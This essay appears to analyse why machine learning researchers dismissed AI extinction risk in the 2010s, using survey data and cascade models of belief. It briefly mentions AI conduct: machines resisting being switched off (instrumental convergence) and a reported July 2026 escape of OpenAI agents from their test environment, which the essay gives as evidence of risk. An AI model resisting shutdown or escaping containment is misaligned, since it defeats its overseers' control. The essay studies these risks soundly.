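About 85% of the 18,459 people whom Grace and colleagues contacted at working email addresses in 2023 did not reply. Of those who did, 58%, or about 1,570 published AI researchers, took the possibility of an extremely bad outcome seriously enough to give it at least a 5% chance. The share among everyone contacted would be 8.5% if all the people who did not reply would have given a lower figure, and 94% if they would all have given at least 5%. The survey results alone can't rule out either extreme.

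There are good reasons to think the true figure is far from 8.5%. The FAQ explains that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have declined because they thought extinction was a silly subject. If the subject had annoyed them, many would have quit on reaching it, but 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Only one respondent in ten described the social effects of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest. Among respondents who had thought little or very little about those effects, Grace found a median estimate of 5% for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, the same as for all respondents.

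Some recipients probably guessed the topic anyway, because the invitation named some of the organisers and linked to earlier surveys. Grace knew of a few people who had declined because of their opinions. Her very small informal poll suggested that such people might make up a tenth of non-respondents, but she doubted the share was that high. Open Philanthropy, which also funds a great deal of AI safety work, partly funded the survey. Grace replies that such funding was easy to get and that much of it was used to pay respondents, to make the sample less biased.

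The surveys under-represent eminent researchers and those in industry, which matters for the history of dismissal because these were also the people reporters quoted. The 2016 respondents had been in the field for 8.6 years on average and had about 2,700 citations, compared with 11.1 years and 4,500 citations for a sample of non-respondents. In 2023, people in industry and people with at least a thousand citations were also less likely to respond. But seniority had little effect on the 2023 estimates of the worst outcome, so the imbalance probably did not distort the median much.

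It is less clear what respondents meant by 5%. Many people say 5% when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out", and might have written 0.1% if the form had encouraged it. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their estimates were nearly a million times lower when the researchers first showed them the odds of some very improbable events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, and those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, but nobody seems to have run the same test on AI researchers.

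Some evidence in the 2023 survey suggests that respondents gave rough estimates. Grace and colleagues asked one group for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and another for the chance that people's inability to control AI would do so. The second is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet 51% of the second group answered at least 10%, compared with 47% of the first. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the median was 10% in the second group and 5% in the first, presumably because so many people chose one of those two round numbers.

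Karger's team also ran a forecasting tournament in 2022, with different participants and more precise questions. Its AI experts gave a median of 3% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about world events, gave 0.38%. If forecasting skill matters more here than knowledge of AI, the surveys of researchers overstate the danger, though they are still evidence of what researchers believed.

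### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

These surveys measured what researchers believed. Far fewer people have tried to measure whether researchers knew what their colleagues believed, which is a harder question.

In the 2016 survey, Grace's team asked respondents how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. AI Impacts reports that more than half chose "not much". The forecasts varied so widely that many of these respondents must have been wrong, and they seem to have assumed that their own date was typical.

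The best measurement comes from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. In May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They asked whether respondents agreed with various statements and what share of their colleagues would agree. The team wanted to know whether people were acting on false ideas about their own field, and gave the example of a young researcher who avoids an important topic because they wrongly believe the community doesn't value it.

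On AGI, 58% of respondents agreed that understanding its potential development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards it. Respondents guessed that their peers would be split in much the same way, and Michael and colleagues concluded that the community knew AGI was controversial.

Respondents' roughly correct guess about AGI is weak evidence that they knew what their colleagues thought. If people have no idea what their colleagues think, their guesses will tend to average out near the middle, and will look accurate whenever opinion is divided. The guesses were not always so close to the middle, but on four other statements, about quite different subjects, the average guess was between 47% and 51%, while actual agreement ranged from 17% to 63%. The largest error was about whether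 simply scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field. Respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues believed this, but only 17% did.

In the same survey, 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions by AI systems could lead to a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Agreement was higher among women, at 46%. Some who disagreed commented that they would have accepted a milder comparison than nuclear war. But "plausible" can mean anything from a remote possibility to a serious likelihood. The sample was also much less systematic than Grace's. Michael and colleagues counted 327 qualifying researchers, about 5% of those eligible. They recruited largely through Twitter and mailing lists, and 58% of the respondents were in the United States.

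No comparable study exists for the mid-2010s, when dismissal was strongest. By 2022 the subject had been in the news for eight years, long enough for researchers to notice that they disagreed about it.

In the 2022 survey by Grace and colleagues, 59% of respondents said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research to a large extent or almost entirely. In their 2023 survey, 55% said so. The 2016 respondents had described the misunderstandings in their own words, and their most common complaint was that people underestimate how far away AGI is at the current rate of progress. Other complaints were that people expect AI to control or fight us, or have taken their ideas from fiction.

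Most respondents thought that other people's fears rested largely on mistakes, but most also gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. These opinions are compatible, because the question about fears covered every kind of future risk, including unemployment, and a researcher can find the public's ideas about robots ridiculous and still be uneasy about Russell's argument. But anyone who heard such a researcher complain about the public could easily have concluded that the researcher saw no danger at all.

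### Familiarity and concern

Holden Karnofsky assumed in 2007 that experts who seemed unconcerned had examined the argument and found a flaw. The surveys give some idea of how many had examined it. In 2016, a third of Grace and colleagues' respondents had thought very little or a little about when HLMI might arrive, and 8% had thought about it a great deal. In the 2023 questionnaire, having thought "a little" about the social effects of such machines could mean that the subject had come up in conversation a few times.

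Severin Field tested knowledge more directly in *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts. It found that 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's coffee robot. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

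Field's result is consistent with many researchers having dismissed an argument they had never encountered, but it does not prove this. Researchers' opinions may instead have affected what they read, since people who already find the danger credible have more reason to read about it and learn the vocabulary than people who find it absurd. Some researchers may also have known the idea without knowing the term. A researcher who had never heard the phrase "instrumental convergence" might still have thought about machines that resist being switched off, and decided that engineers would deal with them.

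## Cascade or independent judgement: testing the explanations

In the 2010s most machine learning researchers expected human-level AI to take decades and thought that work on its safety could wait. They may have reached these views independently, copied colleagues who seemed to know better, or gone along with the common view to protect their reputations. Economists have models of copying and of going along, and the two predict different evidence.

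### Copying people who seem to know better

Bikhchandani and colleagues' example of a queue of kidney patients illustrates a model that three of them, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, published in 1992. In a version for AI risk, researchers decide one after another whether the risk deserves their attention. One answer is right, and at the outset both look equally likely. Each researcher has a private signal, such as an impression from reading or laboratory work, which points to the right answer with probability *p*. Each also sees what the earlier researchers decided, but not their signals. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

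Let *p* be 0.7. The first researcher has only a private signal and follows it. The second researcher makes the same choice if their own signal agrees with it. If their signal disagrees, the two signals cancel out and the second researcher flips a coin.

Suppose the first two researchers both choose dismissal. To the third researcher, the first choice favours dismissal by 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33 to 1. The second choice is weaker evidence because it may have come from the coin. The second researcher would have agreed with probability 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85 if dismissal is right, and 0.3 + 0.7/2 = 0.65 if it is wrong. That adds a factor of 0.85/0.65, or 1.31, so the two choices together favour dismissal by about 3.05 to 1. If the third researcher's own signal points the other way, it does so by only 2.33 to 1, so they dismiss the risk whatever their signal. The fourth researcher can work this out, so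 they learn nothing from the third choice and copy too, as does everyone after them.

After two people, the probability that a cascade has begun is *p*(1 + *p*)/2 = 0.595 for the right answer and (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2 = 0.195 for the wrong one. With probability *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.21 the two disagree, and the next pair starts again. Nearly every long line ends up in a cascade, and about a quarter of those cascades are wrong (0.195/0.79). A single researcher with one signal is wrong 30% of the time, so a hundred researchers in a line are only slightly more reliable than one.

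If each researcher has a 70% chance of being right, agreement among ten who judge separately favours their view by (0.7/0.3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1. If a cascade began with the first two and the other eight followed, the same agreement favours it by only about 3 to 1. An outsider who sees only ten identical answers cannot tell which figure applies.

The model also implies that cascades are fragile. If someone publishes new evidence against the common view, no stronger than one person's private signal, the odds in the cascade fall from 3.05 to 1.31, and the next researcher with a contrary signal will act on it. Among the ten independent judges, the odds fall from 4,800 to about 2,050, and nobody has reason to change sides.

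### Waiting for others to speak

Timur Kuran developed a different model, which he first used to explain why revolutions surprise people, and its logic reappears in his 1999 paper with Cass Sunstein. In this model, people already know what they think, but each person has a threshold, the share of the group that must already be speaking before that person will speak too.

Scott Alexander describes a related case in *Give Up Seventy Percent Of The Way Through The Hyperstitious Slur Cascade*. When people start calling an ordinary word offensive, he keeps using it until the campaign is about 70% of the way to success and then gives in, which he calls "a compromise between principle and self-preservation".

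Suppose that ten researchers in a department all privately think AI risk is serious. One will say so whatever the others do. Two will say so once 20% of the department has, and the other seven have thresholds of 30%, 40% and so on up to 90%. The first researcher speaks, but that is only 10% of the department. The other nine all have higher thresholds, so they stay quiet, and a visitor would conclude that one eccentric researcher is worried about AI risk and the rest are not.

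Then one of the two researchers with a 20% threshold gets tenure and decides to speak anyway. That brings the share speaking to 20%, which is enough for the other. Three speakers are enough for the person at 30%, four for the person at 40%, and soon all ten are speaking. The department seems to have changed its mind completely, even though none of the ten researchers has changed their opinion.

The result depends heavily on details that nobody can observe. If the person with a 30% threshold had needed 40%, the process would have stopped at three speakers. A department with ten worried people could therefore appear to have one, three or ten.

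### What each explanation predicts

| Evidence | Independent judgement | Informational cascade | Reputational cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous answers | Match public statements | Match public statements, because people believe what they have copied | Show more concern than public statements do |
| Reasons given | Specific, and different from person to person | Few, or an appeal to what other experts think | Few, repeated, or about the worried people themselves |
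| Depth of study | Most people have examined the argument | A few early people have, and the rest have not | Could be anything, since people hide what they think |
| Who speaks first | People with the best evidence | People with unusually strong evidence of their own | People with little to lose |
| What triggers change | New evidence, in proportion to its strength | Even modest public evidence | A visible speaker, even without new evidence |

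Anonymous answers can reveal people who hide their views, but they can't separate independent judgement from an informational cascade, because someone who sincerely adopts others' views gives the same answer in private as in public. Telling these apart requires evidence of why people held their views and what they had read.

### Anonymous answers

Andrew Ng's main reasons for not working on AI risk were that human-level AI was far off and that the work would not be productive yet. Both opinions were also common in the confidential survey of 2016. Because their answers were confidential, researchers had nothing to gain by saying what their colleagues wanted to hear, so most of them probably meant what they said. This is good evidence that the two beliefs did not come from a reputational cascade.

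The ridicule of AI risk is hard to reconcile with what researchers said anonymously. Yampolskiy lists dozens of terms that critics used for the concern or for people who held it, including "pseudoscientific", "luddite" and "AI weenies". Yet few of the 2016 respondents denied that Russell had identified a real problem, and the typical respondent gave a one-in-twenty chance of a disaster such as human extinction. Researchers with those opinions might reasonably have called the danger unlikely or the concern premature, but they had little reason to call worried people luddites.

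The people who ridiculed the idea were not necessarily worried about it in private. Some were not AI researchers; the phrase "AI weenies" comes from a web developer. Others may have belonged to the minority who saw no real problem. The AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump presumably meant it, since the comment was anonymous. Demonstrating preference falsification would require comparing the same people's public and private statements, which these surveys did not do. They do show that the mockers were unrepresentative and that a great many researchers with milder opinions did not contradict them in public.

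A later comparison gives the reputational explanation more support. Extinction went from an embarrassing subject in 2016 to a respectable one in 2023, but researchers' median estimate of the danger was the same in both years. The change in what people said therefore probably had a lot to do with what they felt able to say. Some private opinions did change, though, since support for safety research grew.

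### Russell's report of private concern

The best testimony of hidden concern in the field comes from Stuart Russell, who said that senior colleagues were privately taking the issue very seriously. Slate Star Codex quoted his remark in May 2015.

Russell was in a good position to know. According to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he drafted the open letter that came out of the Puerto Rico conference and was the first to sign it. Thousands more signed, including leading researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft, and by the end of March about 300 research groups had applied for a share of Musk's donation. This looks a little like the department in which one more person speaking up frees the rest to do so. But the letter asked only for AI systems that are "robust and beneficial" and do what people want, which a researcher could endorse without believing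 in any risk of extinction. Research groups also apply for grants because they need funding.

Russell's report is only an anecdote, but it roughly matches the anonymous survey answers, which support it better than the signatures do. If his senior colleagues resembled the 2016 respondents, about four in ten of those he spoke to would have called his problem important. That survey reached relatively few eminent researchers, but the top-cited authors who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey were not complacent either.

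It's less clear that these colleagues were hiding anything. Russell described people who had said nothing, not people who had said something they didn't believe. Before 2014 few reporters were asking AI researchers about extinction, so a researcher could have an opinion for years without any occasion to publish it. Some may also have only just formed their opinion. CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* summarises his view that senior researchers were considerably more optimistic about the field's prospects than they had been even a few years earlier. Researchers who had only recently started to think that AI might succeed would have had little time to voice any worries about it.

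Geoffrey Hinton, who was as senior as anyone in the field, is a counterexample, because his gloomy remarks in the *New Yorker* in November 2015 did him no obvious harm. Russell's report would be much stronger evidence of a reputational cascade if a senior researcher had later said they were worried in 2014 and kept quiet to protect their reputation, but the best-known converts of the 2020s did not say that.

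### Reasons and reading

An informational cascade starts when people can see a conclusion but not the evidence behind it. The AAAI panel of 2009 and the AI100 panel of 2016 both published conclusions without giving the evidence for them. Russell compared the AI100 panel's sentence about superhuman robots to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. Anyone who trusted the members of either panel might reasonably have assumed that those members had unpublished reasons.

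Some people did dismiss the risk because experts had. Yampolskiy includes "Majority of AI Researchers is not Worried" among the objections to concern about AI risk, and someone who offers that as an argument is openly copying the researchers' view. Holden Karnofsky did something similar for years, as did the magazines that cited "genuine A.I. researchers" and the White House officials who cited a consensus of private-sector experts. But all of them were outside the field. There is much less evidence that machine learning researchers dismissed the risk because other researchers had.

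The prominent sceptics generally gave reasons of their own. Ng cited the inefficiency of machine translation, LeCun the lack of autonomous systems, and Brooks decades of trouble with robots. Oren Etzioni had been an early leader in AI safety, as Yampolskiy notes, so he is very unlikely to have adopted his opinion from people who knew more about the subject. The sceptics' arguments were sometimes poor, but in a cascade we would expect fewer and more similar arguments.

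Ordinary researchers are harder to assess because most of them wrote nothing about the risk. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Russell describes how technical audiences reacted when he first raised the subject. He could almost see thought bubbles beginning "But, but, but..." over their heads. Some denied that the problem was real, some said that something else mattered more or that it was best not to mention it, and others proposed an instant solution. They were making up objections on the spot, so they were not copying anyone, but they had been thinking about the problem for perhaps a minute.

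Independence adds little when the individual judgements are hasty. In the informational model, if a minute's thought gives the right answer 55% of the time instead of 70%, agreement among ten independent people favours their view by (0.55/0.45)^10, or about 7 to 1. That is closer to the cascade's 3 to 1 than to the 4,800 to 1 for ten independent judgements at 70% accuracy.

There are other signs of haste. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir by someone who spent twelve years arguing about AI risk, recalls that critics often dismissed *Superintelligence* as "philosophy". The writer clearly sides with those worried about AI, but the complaint is plausible, since calling a book philosophy is a convenient reason not to read it. Alexander noticed in 2015 that one expert thought superintelligence was safe because "smart computers won't create their own goals". He wrote that anyone who had read Bostrom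 would know this was exactly the problem, because a machine that keeps the goal people gave it can still be dangerous if the goal is wrong.

Russell told Quanta Magazine that he put a section called "What if we do succeed?" into the first edition of his textbook, in 1994, because people in AI "weren't really thinking about that very much". He supposed they weren't because success was just too far away. David McAllester similarly wrote on his blog that most computer science academics dismissed "any talk of real success in artificial intelligence".

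On this account, most researchers never assessed the danger itself. They judged from what they knew about their own programs that human-level AI was remote, so they saw no reason to study what it might do. This explanation doesn't require them to have copied one another or feared ridicule. If it is right, their agreement was some evidence about timing but almost none about safety, because very few of them had formed an independent judgement about safety.

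### Who spoke first

Alexander wrote in 2019 about "respectability cascades", in which a taboo opinion becomes acceptable one rank at a time. He explains in *Give Up Seventy Percent Of The Way Through The Hyperstitious Slur Cascade* that each respectable person who supports a taboo thing makes it safer for somebody more respectable to do the same. An index to his later blog lists two uses of the term, both from May 2021 and neither about AI. He uses it in *The Rise And Fall Of Online Culture Wars* to describe how criticism of social justice activism became acceptable, and in *Theses On The Current Moment* as his best guess about how the conformity of the 1950s broke down.

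Still, the idea fits AI risk quite well. Alexander's account begins with "extremely non-respectable people" who don't mind becoming outcasts, and the best-known early advocate of AI safety was a self-taught writer with no degree. Later advocates included an Oxford philosopher, then two billionaires and a famous physicist, and in 2023 two Turing Award winners.

Several people, however, spoke out earlier than a cascade would predict. Russell had raised the question in his textbook long before, and according to *Diary of a Doomer* he began speaking out in 2013 on a panel at IJCAI, one of the main AI conferences, before Bostrom's book appeared or Musk recommended it. McAllester, Shane Legg and Andrew Davison were also early, and Davison expected speaking out to hurt him in some way. The cascade model can account for these people if we give them thresholds of zero, but if we assign thresholds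 afterwards, it will fit any order of speakers. Independent judgement also predicts that the people who spent the most time on a question would be the first to speak about it, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom worked on little else.

There is better evidence of pressure to keep quiet than of people giving in to it. One example is the engineer's account of how colleagues received the subject over lunch. Yampolskiy also reports that a paper on malevolent AI, meaning AI deliberately designed to do harm, led some senior researchers to contact its authors because they worried about how such a publication might affect the development and funding of AI research. Their concern was for the whole field, much like Drew McDermott's in his 1984 plea for modesty, and researchers may have accepted this kind of pressure more out of loyalty than fear.

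### What changed people's minds

If dismissal had been an informational cascade among researchers, modest public evidence should have been enough to end it. By 2015 there was a good deal. Computers could recognise objects and speech, and a DeepMind program had learned to play Atari games better than people within hours, starting with no knowledge of what was on the screen. "If your newborn baby did that you would think it was possessed," Russell told Quanta Magazine. Bart Selman said that year that many researchers had indeed changed their minds about how soon human-level AI might come. GPT-3 followed in 2020. But open dismissal remained respectable throughout, which suggests that it had firmer support than a couple of early opinions. (People do overlook public evidence, so this counts only moderately against a cascade.)

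The reputational explanation predicts that a famous speaker can change things without new evidence. Something like that happened in 2014, when Musk's remarks drew enormous attention to a book whose arguments had been available for years in other forms. One MIRI employee at the time later recalled that Musk had a huge impact and that an article co-written by Hawking had almost none. But Musk mainly changed what newspapers wrote about. Selman did not mention him among the reasons researchers had changed their minds, and many of the researchers whom reporters called were annoyed.

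In 2023, new evidence and warnings from famous people came almost together. GPT-4 was released only eleven weeks before the statement on extinction, and Hinton resigned in between. A researcher who began to speak about the risk that summer might have been reacting to the model, to Hinton, or to both, and there is no comparison case with only one of these influences.

The first people to change their minds are easier to explain. Hinton and Bengio had little to fear from ridicule, and both said the performance of language models had changed their views. Respondents to the 2023 survey also expected HLMI sooner than respondents in 2022 had. Evidence probably persuaded a few eminent people, who then made it easier for others to speak.

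### Agreeing without copying

The odds of 4,800 to 1 hold only if the ten judgements were independent. Even if every researcher had judged the matter alone, they would not have been, because the researchers had read the same textbook, learned the same lesson from the AI winters and worked with the same kinds of program.

Suppose all ten researchers receive signals that are each right 70% of the time, and there is only a one-in-ten chance that shared training gives them the same signal. Otherwise, their signals are independent. The probability that all ten are right is then 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.7^10, or about 0.095. The probability that all ten are wrong is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3^10, or about 0.030. Their agreement therefore favours their view by only 3.2 to 1, which is hardly better than a cascade. If the chance of a shared signal is one in a hundred, the ratio is still only about 12 to 1.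 Proving that nobody in machine learning had copied anybody else would therefore restore much less of the consensus's authority than one might expect.

The researchers' mistake about timing doesn't show that they copied, either. Hardly anyone in 2015 knew how far language models would improve with more text and computing power, and people missing the same fact tend to make the same error. Many of those who worried about AI risk, including Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, had long timelines too. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI risk at Bostrom's institute, had collected a table of predictions, and Slate Star Codex noted that the latest date in it was Armstrong's own. These people had every reason to resist the field's opinion, so their long timelines are good evidence that the error didn't come from copying.

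Motivated reasoning is harder to test, because a person who is fooling himself gives the same answers in private. Yampolskiy cites a suggestion by Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, that some people may reject the idea of superintelligence because it threatens their sense of self-worth. This doesn't fit most researchers, who accepted that machines would surpass people eventually. Bengio's account of finding comfort in reassuring arguments fits better, since a researcher can admit that the danger is possible and still find it convenient to believe it won't arrive until after he retires. If careers were the main motive, we might expect the most established researchers to give the lowest estimates, but in 2023 seniority made little difference to estimates of the worst outcome. Motives probably affected how hard people looked at the question more than what they concluded about timing.

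### How far each explanation goes

Independent judgement best explains the belief that AGI was far off and that safety work could wait. Researchers expressed these views confidentially, prominent researchers had their own reasons for them, and even people who were worried about AI risk had similar timelines. But independent judgements were not necessarily careful ones, and a large part of the field had made only a quick judgement, or none, about whether AGI would be dangerous.

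Concern for reputation explains the tone of the public debate better than it explains what researchers believed. It helps explain why researchers who privately saw some danger mostly left ridicule unanswered, and why the field said so much more in 2023 than in 2016 although its median estimate of the risk was the same. Nobody knows how many people kept quiet out of fear and how many because they had nothing urgent to say, but the testimony about mockery makes it likely that fear played some part.

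The informational cascade happened mostly outside machine learning. Reporters, officials and funders saw that experts were unworried, assumed the experts had studied the argument, and repeated the conclusion to others, who then had one more apparent authority to rely on. Some doctoral students surely deferred to their professors in the same way. But most researchers did not need to infer from others that human-level AI was distant, because their daily work with their own programs seemed to show it.

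### The same test for concern about AI risk

Critics also call concern about AI risk a cascade, and in September 2026 they had a good example. Jacob Coxon's post on leaving Anthropic drew more than 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. The quality of Coxon's argument alone cannot explain why his post drew a hundred times as many views as Sharma's. Lichtenberg suggests that a cascade helped to spread it and that the public was readier to listen because it had turned against data centres. OpenAI's agents had also escaped from their test environment in July, which was new evidence of risk, so the causes are as hard to separate as they were in 2023.

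Several of Coxon's former colleagues supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and two other safety researchers there broadly endorsed Coxon's account. They know things about the company that outsiders don't, but they also share an employer and much of their reading. Their opinions, like those of the sceptics with shared training, therefore amount to fewer independent judgements than the number of people suggests. This is even more true of people who learned about the risk from the same few books and then took jobs that the same few funders paid for.

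Concern about AI risk does better than dismissal on the tests of anonymity and published reasons. Researchers already reported some concern in the confidential survey of 2016, when they had no social reason to exaggerate, and the most worried people had published their arguments at length. Concern does worse when its advocates appeal to how many people agree with them. Yampolskiy describes a "scientific consensus" on AI risk, cites open letters with thousands of signatures as evidence of agreement, and calls those who reject it deniers. This is the same kind of argument as "Majority of AI Researchers is not Worried", which he lists as an objection to be answered.

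In the comments under his 2015 post, Alexander said he would accept that worried AI researchers were too biased to trust, as long as critics did not also call everyone outside the field too ignorant. Otherwise, he wrote, "you've successfully ruled out ever trusting anyone."
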